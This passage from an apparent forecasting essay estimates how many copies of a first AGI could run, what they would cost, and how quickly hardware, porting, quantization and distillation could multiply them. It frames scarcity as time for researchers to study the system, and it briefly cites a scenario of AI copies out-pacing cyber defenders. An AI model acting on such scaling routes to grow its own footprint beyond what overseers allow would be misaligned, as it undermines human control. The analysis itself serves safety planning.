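But the two developers are unlikely to have clusters of the same size. To do 25 times as much training in the same 100 days, a developer needs a cluster 25 times as large, and by the formula that cluster can run 5 million copies. The first AGI might therefore start with either 10,000 copies or 5 million, even though it is equally able in both cases.

Developers can also adjust the amount of thinking to the task. Ord gives the example of using a thousand times the normal amount for a deep mathematical problem and the normal amount for more intuitive ones. If one task in a hundred needs a thousand times the usual computation and the rest need the usual amount, the average rises about elevenfold, and the owners can still get about 90,000 copies' worth of work. The AGI would be scarce only for the hardest problems, which probably include some of the research that people would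 most want to see it attempt before they trust it.

Inference scaling could go further than a factor of a hundred. Ord notes that OpenAI's o3 model used 10,000 times as much computation as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model. A factor of 10,000 would reduce the million copies to 100. Only one copy could run if the AGI needed a million times more computation for everything it did. Many methods stop improving well before computation is increased that much, though Ord says developers are quickly finding better ones. Distillation might also bring the number of copies back up.

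### What the first AGI might cost

An AGI that thinks for a long time is expensive as well as scarce. Ord suggests that it might at first cost more than a person, which would leave some time to study it, but the evidence on how the price of AI work compares with wages is mixed.

Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, compared the costs of AI and human work using a chart from METR, an organization that measures how long a task AI agents can complete. A task's length is the time it takes a person. At the task lengths where each model was most economical, an hour's worth of human work cost between $0.40 and $40, compared with $120 for a human software engineer. But costs rose steeply as tasks approached the limit of a model's ability. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. At the limit of its ability, o3 cost $350 an hour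 and failed half the time.

Ord warns that the prices for OpenAI's models were estimates and may be several times too high. His method may also overstate the usual cost, because he divides the budget by the length of a mid-range task, but the budget has to cover the most expensive tasks a model completes. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5 is much lower, at $1 to $10 for a software task that would cost $50 to $100 in human wages.

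More recent prices give a similar range. In its 2026 article, Epoch AI cites reports that some Apple software engineers may spend up to $300 a day on AI, and calculates that this buys about 5 million output tokens from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 or 25 million from Kimi K2.6. If an hour of human work still takes 100,000 to a million tokens, it costs about $6 to $60 with Opus 4.7 and $1.20 to $12 with Kimi K2.6. Both ranges are below the cost of an hour of the engineer's time.

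AI agents in 2026 therefore seem to be cheaper than people at most of the software work they can do. Ord's suggestion could still be right, because his figures show that costs rise sharply when a model is near the limit of its abilities. The first system to match skilled people at everything may be near that limit on many tasks. It could write programs cheaply but cost more than a good lawyer or biologist when doing their work.

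Even so, a high price might not last long. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* cites a September 2026 report that found the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. At that rate, an AGI that initially cost three times as much as a person would match a person's cost in about five months. It would take about eleven months if the AGI initially cost ten times as much, and less than two years if it cost a hundred times as much. The report measured performance on tests in mathematics, science and games. Part of the fall comes from newer models that do the same work more cheaply, so the first AGI itself might stay expensive while a cheaper successor spreads.

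Many copies could also run even if each were expensive. The AI 2027 supplement puts the cost of owning one of Nvidia's B200 chips, the kind in a GB200 rack, at $50,000. If the chips last four years, a rack of 72 costs about $100 an hour. An AGI that needed a whole rack to work at human speed would cost nearly as much an hour as Ord's software engineer, and the racks in Epoch AI's model could run 48,000 copies of it. If one copy needed all those racks, an hour of its work would cost about $5 million.

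Even at prices where an AGI is no longer a bargain, tens of thousands of copies could run. Researchers would have some time when few businesses wanted to use it, but they could not count on the AGI being rare, since a government or a rich company might pay for thousands of copies anyway.

### Copies do not add up like independent workers

Even a correct count of copies can overstate what they could do together, because all copies of an AGI have the same weights and so tend to be wrong about the same things. A thousand human engineers have different educations and habits, so one of them will often notice what the others have missed.

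A standard result in statistics shows how much difference this can make. Suppose that *n* copies answer the same question and somebody averages their answers. If the errors of any two copies have a correlation of *ρ*, the average is as accurate as that of

*n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]

independent advisers. With a correlation of 0.1, ten copies are worth about five independent advisers, and a million copies are worth only ten. Once a few dozen copies have looked at a question, adding more hardly helps. For the same reason, the owners of an AGI can't make it safe just by having thousands of copies check each other's work.

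Shared errors can also turn a small failure into a large one. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that if important institutions depend on the same models, their failures may become correlated.

Many kinds of work also have bottlenecks that more workers can't remove. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes an imagined company that runs 200,000 copies of an AI programmer, which are counted as equal to 50,000 of the best human programmers, each working 30 times faster than a person. The copies make the company's progress in AI methods only four times faster, partly because research needs more than programming. The numbers are guesses, but they illustrate how a huge increase in labor might produce a modest increase in results.

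In other kinds of work, each copy's success counts by itself. Kokotajlo and colleagues also describe thousands of copies of an earlier model searching for weaknesses in computer systems faster than the defenders can respond. The copies may share many blind spots, but only one has to find a way in, and more copies can try more systems at once.

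## How quickly could more machines be found or built?

A developer that wants to run more copies of its AGI than its chips allow can take over machines that other people are using or order new ones. Taking over existing machines requires contracts, money and some engineering, and might take days or months. Building new ones also requires factory capacity, buildings and electricity, and can take years.

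### How much hardware is there to take over?

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. (One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip.) Chips take time to install, so only about 12 to 16 million were running. The largest data center in Epoch AI's records at that time was Amazon's site for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, which had 470,000 H100-equivalents on December 23. The world's running AI chips therefore amounted to about 25 to 35 data centers of that size.

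Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much of this the leading labs were using that month. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta Superintelligence Labs 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. The total of 6.1 million is 38% of the running chips if there were 16 million, and 51% if there were only 12 million. Epoch AI concludes that the five labs probably used less than half. The rest served cloud customers, smaller developers and recommender systems such as the one behind the Instagram feed.

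A lot of AI hardware is outside the leading labs, but adding it would not multiply one lab's capacity by very much. If OpenAI had taken over every running AI chip in the world at the end of 2025, it would have had seven to nine times as much computing capacity as before. That could turn 200,000 copies of an AGI into more than a million, but it would turn two copies into fewer than 20.

### What would slow a takeover down?

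A developer can start with the machines it already controls. OpenAI's computing capacity in 2025 was split about evenly between research and serving customers. To run a new model on the machines that serve customers, the company has to load the new weights and test them, as it does at every release. It could add the research machines by stopping its experiments. It could probably do both within days.

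OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing, so getting more machines would mean renting more. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data center in Memphis with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, a larger data center nearby. Both belong to a direct competitor, SpaceXAI, so rivalry doesn't always prevent a deal. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic's spending on computing rose from about $3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to nearly $10 billion in the third. Rental prices rose by about 30% during the year, so its capacity probably grew less than its spending. Even so, Anthropic expanded very quickly without an AGI.

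The Colossus deal costs up to $15 billion a year, or at most $50,000 per H100-equivalent. At that price, renting the 6 to 10 million H100-equivalents that the five labs were not using would cost up to $300–500 billion a year. An AGI that earned enough to cover its costs could perhaps attract that much money, although renting that many would push up the price.

Customers are already using most of the chips that an AGI's owners would want, often under contracts that last for years. Epoch AI found that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. The owners could pay these customers to give up their chips, but they might not need to. A customer who rents chips to run a weaker model may well prefer to run the AGI on them, which wouldn't require anyone to break a contract.

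Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of the world's AI computing capacity in late 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. A developer could get access to most of this capacity by negotiating with these five companies, but a few refusals would put most of it out of reach. Google and Meta, which own about a third of the world's total, have AI labs of their own and might prefer to wait for their own AGI.

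Governments might also intervene. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the AI computing capacity added worldwide since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. The US government could therefore requisition or block most of the supply by itself. A Chinese developer that could use only domestic machines would have far fewer to take over.

The chips also differ. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's make up over 60% of the total, and Google's and Amazon's account for much of the rest. Software written for one family of chips needs further work to run on another. This is less of a problem for Anthropic, which already rents all three kinds, than for a developer that has used only Nvidia's.

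Diversion may become less important as the leading labs grow. In an example from Epoch AI, two labs together use 20% of the world's AI computing capacity and expand a third faster than the world total. They would double their share in two and a half years and have about 80% within five. Little capacity would then be left to take over from others, but whichever lab built the first AGI would already control an enormous number of machines.

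### What if one copy filled the largest data center?

Scattered machines are useful if each copy of the AGI fits on one rack of chips. But in the 2022 thought experiment, the AGI needs a whole supercomputer, so chips in a hundred small data centers might be useless until somebody moved them to one place.

We can run a modern version of the experiment with Epoch AI's records. Suppose that a developer had finished an AGI on December 23, 2025, and that one copy needed all 470,000 H100-equivalents at New Carlisle. New Carlisle would have been the only site in the records that could run it, since the next largest, Microsoft's in Atlanta, had 370,000.

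The second would have appeared on February 27, 2026, when Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio reached 490,000. By the end of May, four sites could each have run a copy. Epoch AI's projections from June 2026 imply room for about 12 copies at the end of 2026 and about 40 at the start of 2028. The records omit some data centers but concentrate on the largest.

In this case, construction already under way would have provided enough machines for a dozen copies in a year and a few dozen in two. Researchers would have had some time with only a handful of AGIs. Rationing the machines to keep the number of AGIs low would also have been fairly easy, because data centers of that size are visible in satellite images.

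### How long does it take to make new machines?

An AI chip has three main parts that are hard to get. The logic die does the calculations. High-bandwidth memory, or HBM, is made of stacked memory chips that hold the model's weights and working data close to the logic die. Advanced packaging joins the two so data can move quickly between them. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* notes that a single company in Taiwan manufactures almost all of the world's AI chips. That company, TSMC, also does most of the advanced packaging.

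The table gives rough lead times for each step. The middle column assumes that a factory or site already exists and that the buyer goes to the front of the queue.

| Step | With existing facilities | With new facilities |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricating logic dies | 3–4 months | 3–4 years for a new factory |
| Making high-bandwidth memory | about 6 months | 2–3 years |
| Advanced packaging | 1–2 months | 1–2 years |
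| Installing chips in a data center | weeks to 3 months | – |
| Constructing the data center | 4–8 months in an existing building | 1–2 years from empty land |
| Supplying electricity | months, with mobile generators | several years for large turbines or a grid connection |

Many of these steps can happen at the same time, so the whole process takes much less time than the steps added together. A buyer who took over somebody else's place in the queue could have new chips running in an existing building in about eight months. If the buyer had to put up the building first, it would take one or two years. Increasing the world's output of chips beyond what existing factories can make would take about three or four years.

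According to Epoch AI, the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic. In an emergency, TSMC could make AI logic dies on production lines that now make chips for phones and laptops, but it would then have many more logic dies than it could package or supply with memory.

The memory shortage would limit long tasks most, because each copy's KV cache is large on those tasks. Operators already have to move part of the cache to slower storage, according to SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm. Designers could get around the shortage by building chips with less HBM, but each chip would then run fewer copies.

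Getting electricity can take longer than anything else in the table except building a chip factory. Manufacturers of large gas turbines have years of orders to fill, and utilities often need years to connect a new site that uses as much power as a city. Developers have found ways around these delays. At Colossus 1, the company used mobile gas turbines while it waited for more power from the grid. But there are not enough spare turbines for every developer to do this at once.

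### How fast have builders actually been?

The fastest well-known case is xAI's Colossus 1. The company said it went from starting work to running 100,000 Nvidia chips in 122 days in 2024. It had the advantage of converting an old factory and already having the chips on order. In Epoch AI's records, the site reached 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024 and 200,000 in February 2025.

Colossus 2 was much larger and took longer. It had no computing capacity in February 2025, 280,000 H100-equivalents in October and 560,000 the following April. Epoch AI expected it to pass a million in July 2026, about 17 months after the record begins. In November, Epoch AI's *AI chips* called it the world's largest AI data center.

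The site that Oracle operates for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, is more typical, at about a gigawatt, roughly the output of a nuclear reactor. Construction began in mid-2024. The site had 130,000 H100-equivalents in September 2025 and 510,000 in May 2026, and Epoch AI expected a million by November. It therefore took about 15 months to get the first chips running and would take almost two and a half years to finish. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years.

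When the buildings and power are ready, chips can be installed very quickly. Microsoft's site in Wisconsin had no computing capacity on January 28, 2026, and 450,000 H100-equivalents on April 16. In those eleven weeks, it gained almost as much capacity as the New Carlisle site had at the end of 2025. If an AGI arrives during a construction boom, its owners may find many unfinished data centers that need only chips. At the end of 2025, chipmakers had also sold some 4 to 8 million H100-equivalents that nobody was using yet.

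### How fast is the total growing?

The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The record for electrical power has doubled only every ten months, because newer chips do more calculations with the same electricity.

Growth is slower worldwide. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the computing capacity of the chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Growth may have slowed further, but the apparent slowdown is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between two generations of Nvidia chips.

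Raw computing capacity can understate growth in the number of copies that could run, because AI agents also benefit from improvements in memory and in the connections between chips. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold.

If total capacity grows 2.6-fold for another year, factories will make 1.6 times as much capacity in that year as exists now. The owners of an AGI might therefore get more machines by buying the next year's chips than by taking over all the old ones. Broadcom, which produces Google's AI chips, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in one quarter of 2026, enough for four data centers the size of New Carlisle at the end of 2025.

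How much this growth matters depends on how much hardware each copy needs. Suppose 16 million H100-equivalents are running when the AGI arrives, its owners can use all of them, and nobody makes the AGI more efficient. The table shows how long the owners would wait for a million copies. The costs assume $50,000 per H100-equivalent, based on Epoch AI's figures for New Carlisle, which had cost $35 billion when it had about 700,000 H100-equivalents.

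| H100-equivalents per copy | Copies on the first day | Cost of hardware for a million copies | Wait if capacity grows 2.6× a year | Wait if it grows 4.6× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 million | $50 billion | none | none |
| 100 | 160,000 | $5 trillion | 1.9 years | 1.2 years |
| 10,000 | 1,600 | $500 trillion | 6.7 years | 4.2 years |
| 470,000 | 34 | $23,500 trillion | 10.8 years | 6.7 years |

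The last two rows are not realistic forecasts. The world economy produces a little over $100 trillion a year, so the hardware in the bottom row would cost about two centuries of output at present prices. Chips will get cheaper, but Epoch AI already doubts that the leading labs can keep quadrupling their capacity every year once they have taken over the chips that others have now. They would need to more than double their spending each year, starting from an industry total of perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth.

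If a single copy needs a supercomputer, building enough hardware for a million copies would take many years, probably decades. The commenter's relatively safe case would then apply unless somebody made the AGI run on much less hardware. An AGI that needs only one H100-equivalent per copy has no scale-up delay. Build times matter most between these extremes. For example, an AGI that needs a hundred H100-equivalents per copy would start with many thousands of copies and might have a million within two years.

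### How long would it have taken after 1999 or 2009?

The TOP500, a twice-yearly list of the world's fastest supercomputers, shows how long it took for machines like those in the original thought experiment to become common. The fastest machine in November 1999 was ASCI Red, at Sandia National Laboratories, which performed 2.4 trillion operations a second on the list's standard test. Only one other machine exceeded 2 trillion. Seven years later, in November 2006, all 500 machines on the list were faster than ASCI Red had been.

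The fastest supercomputer in November 2009 was Jaguar, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, with 1.76 quadrillion operations a second. The 500th-fastest supercomputer did not exceed that speed until June 2023, thirteen and a half years later. Because progress in supercomputers had slowed, an AGI that appeared in 2009 might have stayed scarce for longer than one that appeared in 1999.

The date when a consumer graphics card caught up with ASCI Red depends on the precision of the arithmetic. The TOP500 test uses 64-bit numbers. In September 2009, AMD's Radeon HD 5870, a gaming card, could do 2.7 trillion operations a second, but only with 32-bit numbers. A consumer card that could match ASCI Red with 64-bit numbers, the Radeon VII, came out in 2019. The delay was therefore ten years for 32-bit numbers and almost twenty for 64-bit numbers.

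No consumer card has matched Jaguar on either measure. Nvidia's GeForce RTX 5090, from 2025, does about 105 trillion 32-bit operations a second, a seventeenth of Jaguar's speed. It comes close to Jaguar only with 4-bit numbers, which are precise enough for running many language models but too imprecise for most of the work Jaguar did.

Memory makes the gap wider. ASCI Red had about 1.2 terabytes, while the Radeon HD 5870 had one gigabyte and the RTX 5090 has 32. An AGI that had filled ASCI Red's memory in 1999 would not fit on a single gaming card today, even though the card can do far more arithmetic.

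These delays occurred when nobody had an AGI to run. If someone had, governments would surely have ordered more supercomputers. ASCI Red contained about 9,600 Intel processors closely related to those in ordinary PCs, and the world was buying over 100 million PCs a year. A single year's production would have supplied enough processors for about 10,000 such machines, though the network that connected them was much more specialized. Intel needed only about 15 months from signing the contract for ASCI Red to first running it at a trillion operations a second.

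A determined government might therefore have had dozens of copies of ASCI Red within two or three years. The seven years in the TOP500 record probably reflect the pace of ordinary demand, and a crash program could have been much quicker. The AGI of 1999 would stay scarce for decades only if its special machine were much harder to manufacture than the real supercomputers of the time, or if its owners chose not to build more.

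### Did people expect hardware to be the bottleneck?

In 2023, Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders argued that it probably would be. Their paper, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, considers AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. They listed ten steps that would have to succeed by 2043, estimated the probability of each assuming the earlier ones had succeeded, and multiplied the probabilities to get 0.4%.

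Two of the steps in Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's forecast concern hardware. They gave a 16% chance, the lowest for any step, that running an AGI would cost less than $25 for each hour of human-equivalent work. They gave a 46% chance that the world would then massively increase its production of chips and power. Their forecast allowed for an AGI that was superhuman but expensive, much like the scarce AGI in the thought experiment.

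The deadline is still 17 years away, but much has changed since the paper was written. Epoch AI's sales data, which are missing some early chips, add up to about 600,000 H100-equivalents sold between the start of 2022 and mid-2023. By the end of 2025 the total was about 20 million, more than thirty times as many. Investors have been paying for a large expansion of chips and power before anybody has an AGI that is cheap to run. In the paper's sequence, the huge expansion comes after the invention of such a system.

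The price of AI work has also diverged from the forecast, at least for software, where an hour's worth of work now often costs less than $25.

The forecast was right that factories and power plants still take years to build. But much of the recent growth came from better chips, and from giving AI a larger share of what existing factories could make. AI chips already use almost all of the advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), so taking capacity from other products would add little more. Replacing the whole human workforce, as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had in mind, would still require far more factories and power plants than the world has, but running a million copies of an AGI as cheap to run as today's models would not.

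## How quickly could the system be moved to cheaper, ordinary machines?

The other route in the 2022 reply was to run the AGI on conventional machines. Its owners could port it with the same weights, or somebody could train a smaller or better-designed model that does the same work with less computation. Porting keeps nearly all of the AGI's abilities but can save only a limited amount of hardware. A new model could save much more, but somebody has to train it first, and it may be worse at some things.

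### Rewriting the code for another chip

Weights are numbers, so they aren't tied to one kind of chip, but the software that runs them is less portable. A language model spends most of its running time in a few small routines called kernels, which engineers tune for one family of chips. A kernel written for Nvidia's chips will not run on Huawei's Ascend chips.

*Intern Lumina U2* (2026) describes how engineers moved the code for a model that interprets and generates images to Ascend. One instruction at the start of each program redirected calls from Nvidia's software to Huawei's, so nobody had to rewrite those calls by hand. One component relied on a kernel that Ascend lacks, and the engineers rebuilt it from Huawei's own. They also had to allow for differences in how the kernels take their inputs and in how much memory each chip has. (They trained the model on Ascend too, so this is an example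 of moving code, not a finished model.)

Another team had more trouble. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026) covers two services that engineers moved from Nvidia to Ascend, one that grades language models' answers and one that tests models on medical images. The move was "far from a recompile". Many of the failures and hard limits came from the chip and Huawei's software, so they would probably affect other models too.

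Code that works on a new chip may still be slow at first. *Silicon Showdown* (Javat and Kazakov, 2026) tested language models on consumer machines. Nvidia's top gaming card, the RTX 5090, took 18 milliseconds to start a reply, while the older RTX 4090 took 8, probably because the software for the new card was immature. On the RTX 5090, the same model produced 151 tokens per second with one version of Nvidia's software and 93 with another.

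Losses of this size would roughly halve the number of copies. That would hardly matter to the owners of an AGI, who could start with a slow port and improve it later. Since leading labs already run their models on several families of chips, moving an AGI from one kind of data center to another would probably take months at most. An AGI whose method depended on an unusual feature of its supercomputer would be harder to move, because engineers might have to redesign the method.

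### Fitting the weights into memory

Gaming cards and PCs pose a different problem because they have too little memory. Developers often store each parameter in 16 bits, or two bytes, so a model with a trillion parameters takes up 2,000 gigabytes. Quantization to 4 bits reduces this to 500 gigabytes, about the size of Kimi K2.6. The RTX 5090, a gaming card, has 32 gigabytes. To fit on it, each of the trillion parameters would have to take up about a quarter of a bit, which would leave no memory for anything else.

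In a 4-bit format, each stored number can take only 16 values, usually with a shared scale for each small group of numbers. According to Javat and Kazakov, Nvidia's 4-bit format is nearly as accurate as 16 bits. In their test, it also made a model with 8 billion parameters run 1.6 times as fast. To fit models of 70 to 80 billion parameters on the card, they had to compress them further, to about two or three bits per number, which they warn makes a model less capable. They measured speed and energy use, but not how much capability was lost.

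Quantization can let a large model fit on a server that would otherwise be too small. *ENEC* (2026) gives the example of Llama 3.1, a model with 405 billion parameters, which needs about 910 gigabytes of memory at 16 bits. A server with eight Ascend 910B2 chips has only 512 gigabytes. At 4 bits, the weights would take up about 220 gigabytes. But large models such as Kimi K2.6 already come in 4-bit form, so if the first AGI did too, its owners would gain little from quantizing it further.

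The weights also have to share the memory with the KV cache. Epoch AI calculated that the largest model that fits on an RTX 5090 has about 40 billion parameters, assuming 4-bit weights, a cache for 8,000 tokens and some memory for the software. A trillion-parameter model is 25 times that size. With 20,000 tokens, a typical output length for some reasoning models, the cache more than doubles and the same calculation leaves room for only about 25 billion parameters.

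Other ordinary machines have more memory. At the April 2026 prices listed in *OpenJarvis* (2026), a $599 graphics card or a $999 Mac Mini could run models with 8 or 9 billion parameters, and workstations costing about $2,000 to $9,000 could run models with about 120 billion. Apple has made computers with up to 512 gigabytes of memory that the graphics processor can use directly. One with the full 512 gigabytes could barely hold the weights of a trillion-parameter model, with almost no room left for a cache.

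### Reading the weights fast enough

A machine that can hold the weights also has to read them for every token it writes. A dense model uses all its weights each time, but many recent models use a design called mixture of experts, which uses only a small part of them for each token. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters per token.

The table shows the most tokens per second that one copy of a trillion-parameter model with 4-bit weights could generate, counting only the time to read the weights. The right-hand column is for a model that uses 37 billion of its parameters per token. The memory speeds come from Javat and Kazakov.

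| Where the weights are | Gigabytes read per second | Dense model | Mixture of experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread over at least 16 gaming cards, which take turns | 1,792 | 3.6 | 97 |
| In a 512-gigabyte Apple computer | 819 | 1.6 | 44 |
| In a PC's main memory, sent to one gaming card | 64 | 0.13 | 3.5 |

If people think at 8 to 10 tokens per second, none of these machines could run a dense model at human speed. The first two could in principle run one copy of a mixture-of-experts model faster than a person thinks. Sixteen RTX 5090s cost about $40,000 in 2025, so the hardware for a trillion-parameter AGI would be too expensive for most households but affordable for a small business.

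The setup in the bottom row is the cheapest and by far the slowest. The connection between a PC's main memory and its graphics card carries only 32 to 64 gigabytes per second. When Javat and Kazakov ran models of 70 to 80 billion parameters in this setup, they got less than a tenth of the speed they got with the whole model on the card.

Ordinary machines are only somewhat less energy-efficient than data-center chips when the model fits in their memory. *Intelligence per Watt* (2025) ran the same models on an Apple M4 Max and on Nvidia's B200 data-center chip, and the B200 delivered 1.4 times as much accuracy per watt. However, a data center can also run hundreds of copies of a model each time it reads the weights, which a PC with nearly full memory can't do.

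### Splitting one copy across many machines

If no single machine is big enough to hold the model, several can each hold some of its layers. The first machine runs its layers and passes the result to the second, and so on to the last, which produces a token. The copy can't start on its next token until this one is finished.

*Pre-Compiled Pipeline Shards for Distributed LLM Inference on Intel AI PC Fleets* (2026) mentions the best-known example, Petals, which ran the 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM on volunteers' graphics cards over the internet at about one token per second.

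A rough calculation gives a similar speed for a larger model. Suppose 16 home computers share the model, messages take 50 milliseconds to get from one computer to the next, and each connection carries 100 megabits per second. *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization* (2026) puts the data passed between stages at about 100 kilobytes, which takes another 8 milliseconds to send. Sixteen steps of 58 milliseconds add up to 0.93 seconds per token, so the model would run at about a ninth of the speed of human thought. Faster graphics cards would not help much, because nearly all of this time is spent waiting for the network.

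Inside a data center, engineers usually split each layer across several chips so that the chips all work on the same token at once. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) explains that the chips then have to combine their results in every layer before any of them can go on. With 60 layers and two exchanges per layer, a token needs 120 exchanges, which take about a millisecond in total at 10 microseconds each. Over the internet, at 50 milliseconds each, they would take six seconds.

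Better software helps somewhat. *Parallax* (2025) describes a system that decides which layers each computer should hold and which chain of computers should handle each request. It reduced the delay for the slowest replies by a factor of up to 2.6 compared with earlier systems of this kind. But software can't eliminate the delay between computers in different cities, because signals can't travel faster than light.

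Scattered computers are better suited to running many slow copies than one fast copy. While one machine processes a token for one copy, the other fifteen can process tokens for other copies, so the group can run at least 16 copies at about one token per second each. The 2022 thought experiment assumed that ordinary computers would add little to the AGI's abilities. That is realistic for the speed of a single copy, but much less so for the total amount of work all the copies can do.

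### Getting the same ability from a smaller model

If an AGI fills a data center, developers would need a different model to run on a PC, because porting can't shrink the original that much. The most direct way to make one is distillation, in which developers have the large model answer a great many questions and then train a smaller model on the answers.

A small model trained on a larger one's outputs can keep a narrow skill much more easily than broad knowledge. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares DeepSeek-R1 with smaller models that DeepSeek trained this way. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, R1 scored 71.5%. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 62.1%, the 7-billion model 49.1%, and the 1.5-billion model 33.8%, not far above the 25% that guessing would get. On MATH, a set of competition problems, even the smallest model scored 83.9%, compared with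 R1's 97.3%.

The distilled 32-billion-parameter model fits on a gaming graphics card, while R1 is far too large for one. In this case, distillation cut memory use by about 95% and moderately reduced ability. It saved much less computation, because R1 uses only 37 billion parameters for each token.

OpenAI's "mini" models are another example. Epoch AI infers from their speed that they plausibly have several times fewer parameters than the models they are based on. In blind comparisons, people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only 56% of the time, though the mini models do worse on tasks that involve recalling a lot of facts. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can make models several times more efficient across a broad range of tasks, but would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller could do everything its teacher does.

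Distillation needs surprisingly little text. According to Epoch AI, about 4 billion tokens are enough to distill R1. The example cluster from earlier, which could run a million copies, would generate that much in about seven minutes, while a single copy at 10 tokens per second would need almost 13 years. If only one copy of an AGI could run, it would therefore be hard to distill, and its owners would also want to use that copy for other work.

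### How far behind are cheap and open models?

Better data, designs and training methods also let smaller models do what larger ones did before. Researchers have measured how long this takes by comparing the best models overall with the best open-weight models, which anyone can download.

In August 2025, Epoch AI compared open-weight models that fit on a single top gaming card with the leading models. It fitted a straight line to each group's scores over time on each of four measures. By these lines, the gaming-card models trailed by an average of 7.4 months on GPQA, 7.3 months on MMLU-Pro (a broader test of knowledge and reasoning), and 6.3 months on an index compiled by Artificial Analysis. They trailed by 12.4 months on LM Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers.

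The index includes the other two tests, so the three results are not independent. The longer lag on LM Arena may mean that developers of small models aim more for high test scores than for usefulness. Epoch AI warns that the real lag may be somewhat longer. It assumed only 8,000 tokens of input and output in total, which makes the gaming card look more capable than it would be for long tasks.

Still, some of the changes were large. Epoch AI lists GPT-4 at 1.8 trillion parameters and gives its June 2023 version a rating of 1,275 on LM Arena. A year later, Google's Gemma 2 reached 1,286 with 27 billion parameters, so users liked its answers at least as much even though it was 67 times smaller.

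More recent studies cover open-weight models of any size. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and found the last date when the leading model at the time was not clearly better. The average gap was four months, up from the three months it found in October 2025. This method counts an open model as having caught up even in close cases, and requiring it to score strictly higher lengthens the gap to six months. Epoch AI thinks the true gap may be longer still, because open models tend to do worse on tests with private questions and labs don't release all their best closed models.

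Lags also vary by subject. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, puts the lag in cyber ability at 6 to 7 months in October 2026, and the lag on a visual test about assembling furniture at about 7 months in September. In the summer, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber* found a shorter cyber lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 for models released in 2025. It used different tests and an earlier open model than Epoch did, so the two results don't show that the gap has widened again.

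AISI also compared costs on tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, and DeepSeek V4-Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28. Another open model, GLM-5.2, cost $6.12 per task, against $15.17 for Claude Opus 4.6. AISI used the developers' advertised prices, so profit margins may explain part of the difference. DeepSeek's model fell further behind on longer tasks.

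These open models are large. Z.ai built GLM-5.3, the leader in Epoch AI's October cyber comparison, on a model with 700 billion parameters, as eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) reports. At 4 bits per parameter, it would fill the memory of about eleven RTX 5090s. The lag of four to seven months therefore applies to people with a good server, and an ability takes longer to reach a gaming PC.

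### How fast does the price fall?

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) gives the most careful estimate of falling costs. It uses prices from the Internet Archive for April 2024 to October 2025 to calculate the cost of running each model on a whole test, including the tokens used for reasoning. Studies of token prices alone miss that a model with a low price per token can still be expensive to run if it uses many tokens to reason.

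They then estimated how much the price of a given score fell each year, using only models that were cheaper or better than everything before them. For GPQA, the price fell by a factor of 5.3 a year, with a 90% confidence interval from 2.4 to 11.5. For a set of competition math problems, it fell by a factor of 11.7, with an interval from 5.3 to 26. For SWE-bench, a test of fixing software problems, they had only 13 data points. They estimated a factor of 4.7, but the interval ran from 0.7 to 32, so the price might not have fallen at all.

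Part of the fall in price came from competition between sellers and part from cheaper chips. To isolate the effect of better algorithms, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models, which shouldn't carry large profit margins because many companies can sell them. After they divided out the yearly improvement in hardware prices, about a threefold gain per year remained. This result depends heavily on which models they count. When they include all the open-weight models in the data, even those that didn't improve on earlier models, the GPQA figure shows no gain from algorithms.

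If the number of chips needed to run an AGI fell threefold a year, a copy that initially needed 100 chips would fit on one after about four years. A copy that needed 10,000 would take more than eight years, and one that needed the 470,000 in the earlier example would take about twelve. The confidence interval for GPQA runs from 1.5-fold to 6.8-fold a year, which gives a range of 5 to 21 years for the 10,000-chip case. These figures don't account for growth in the number of chips available.

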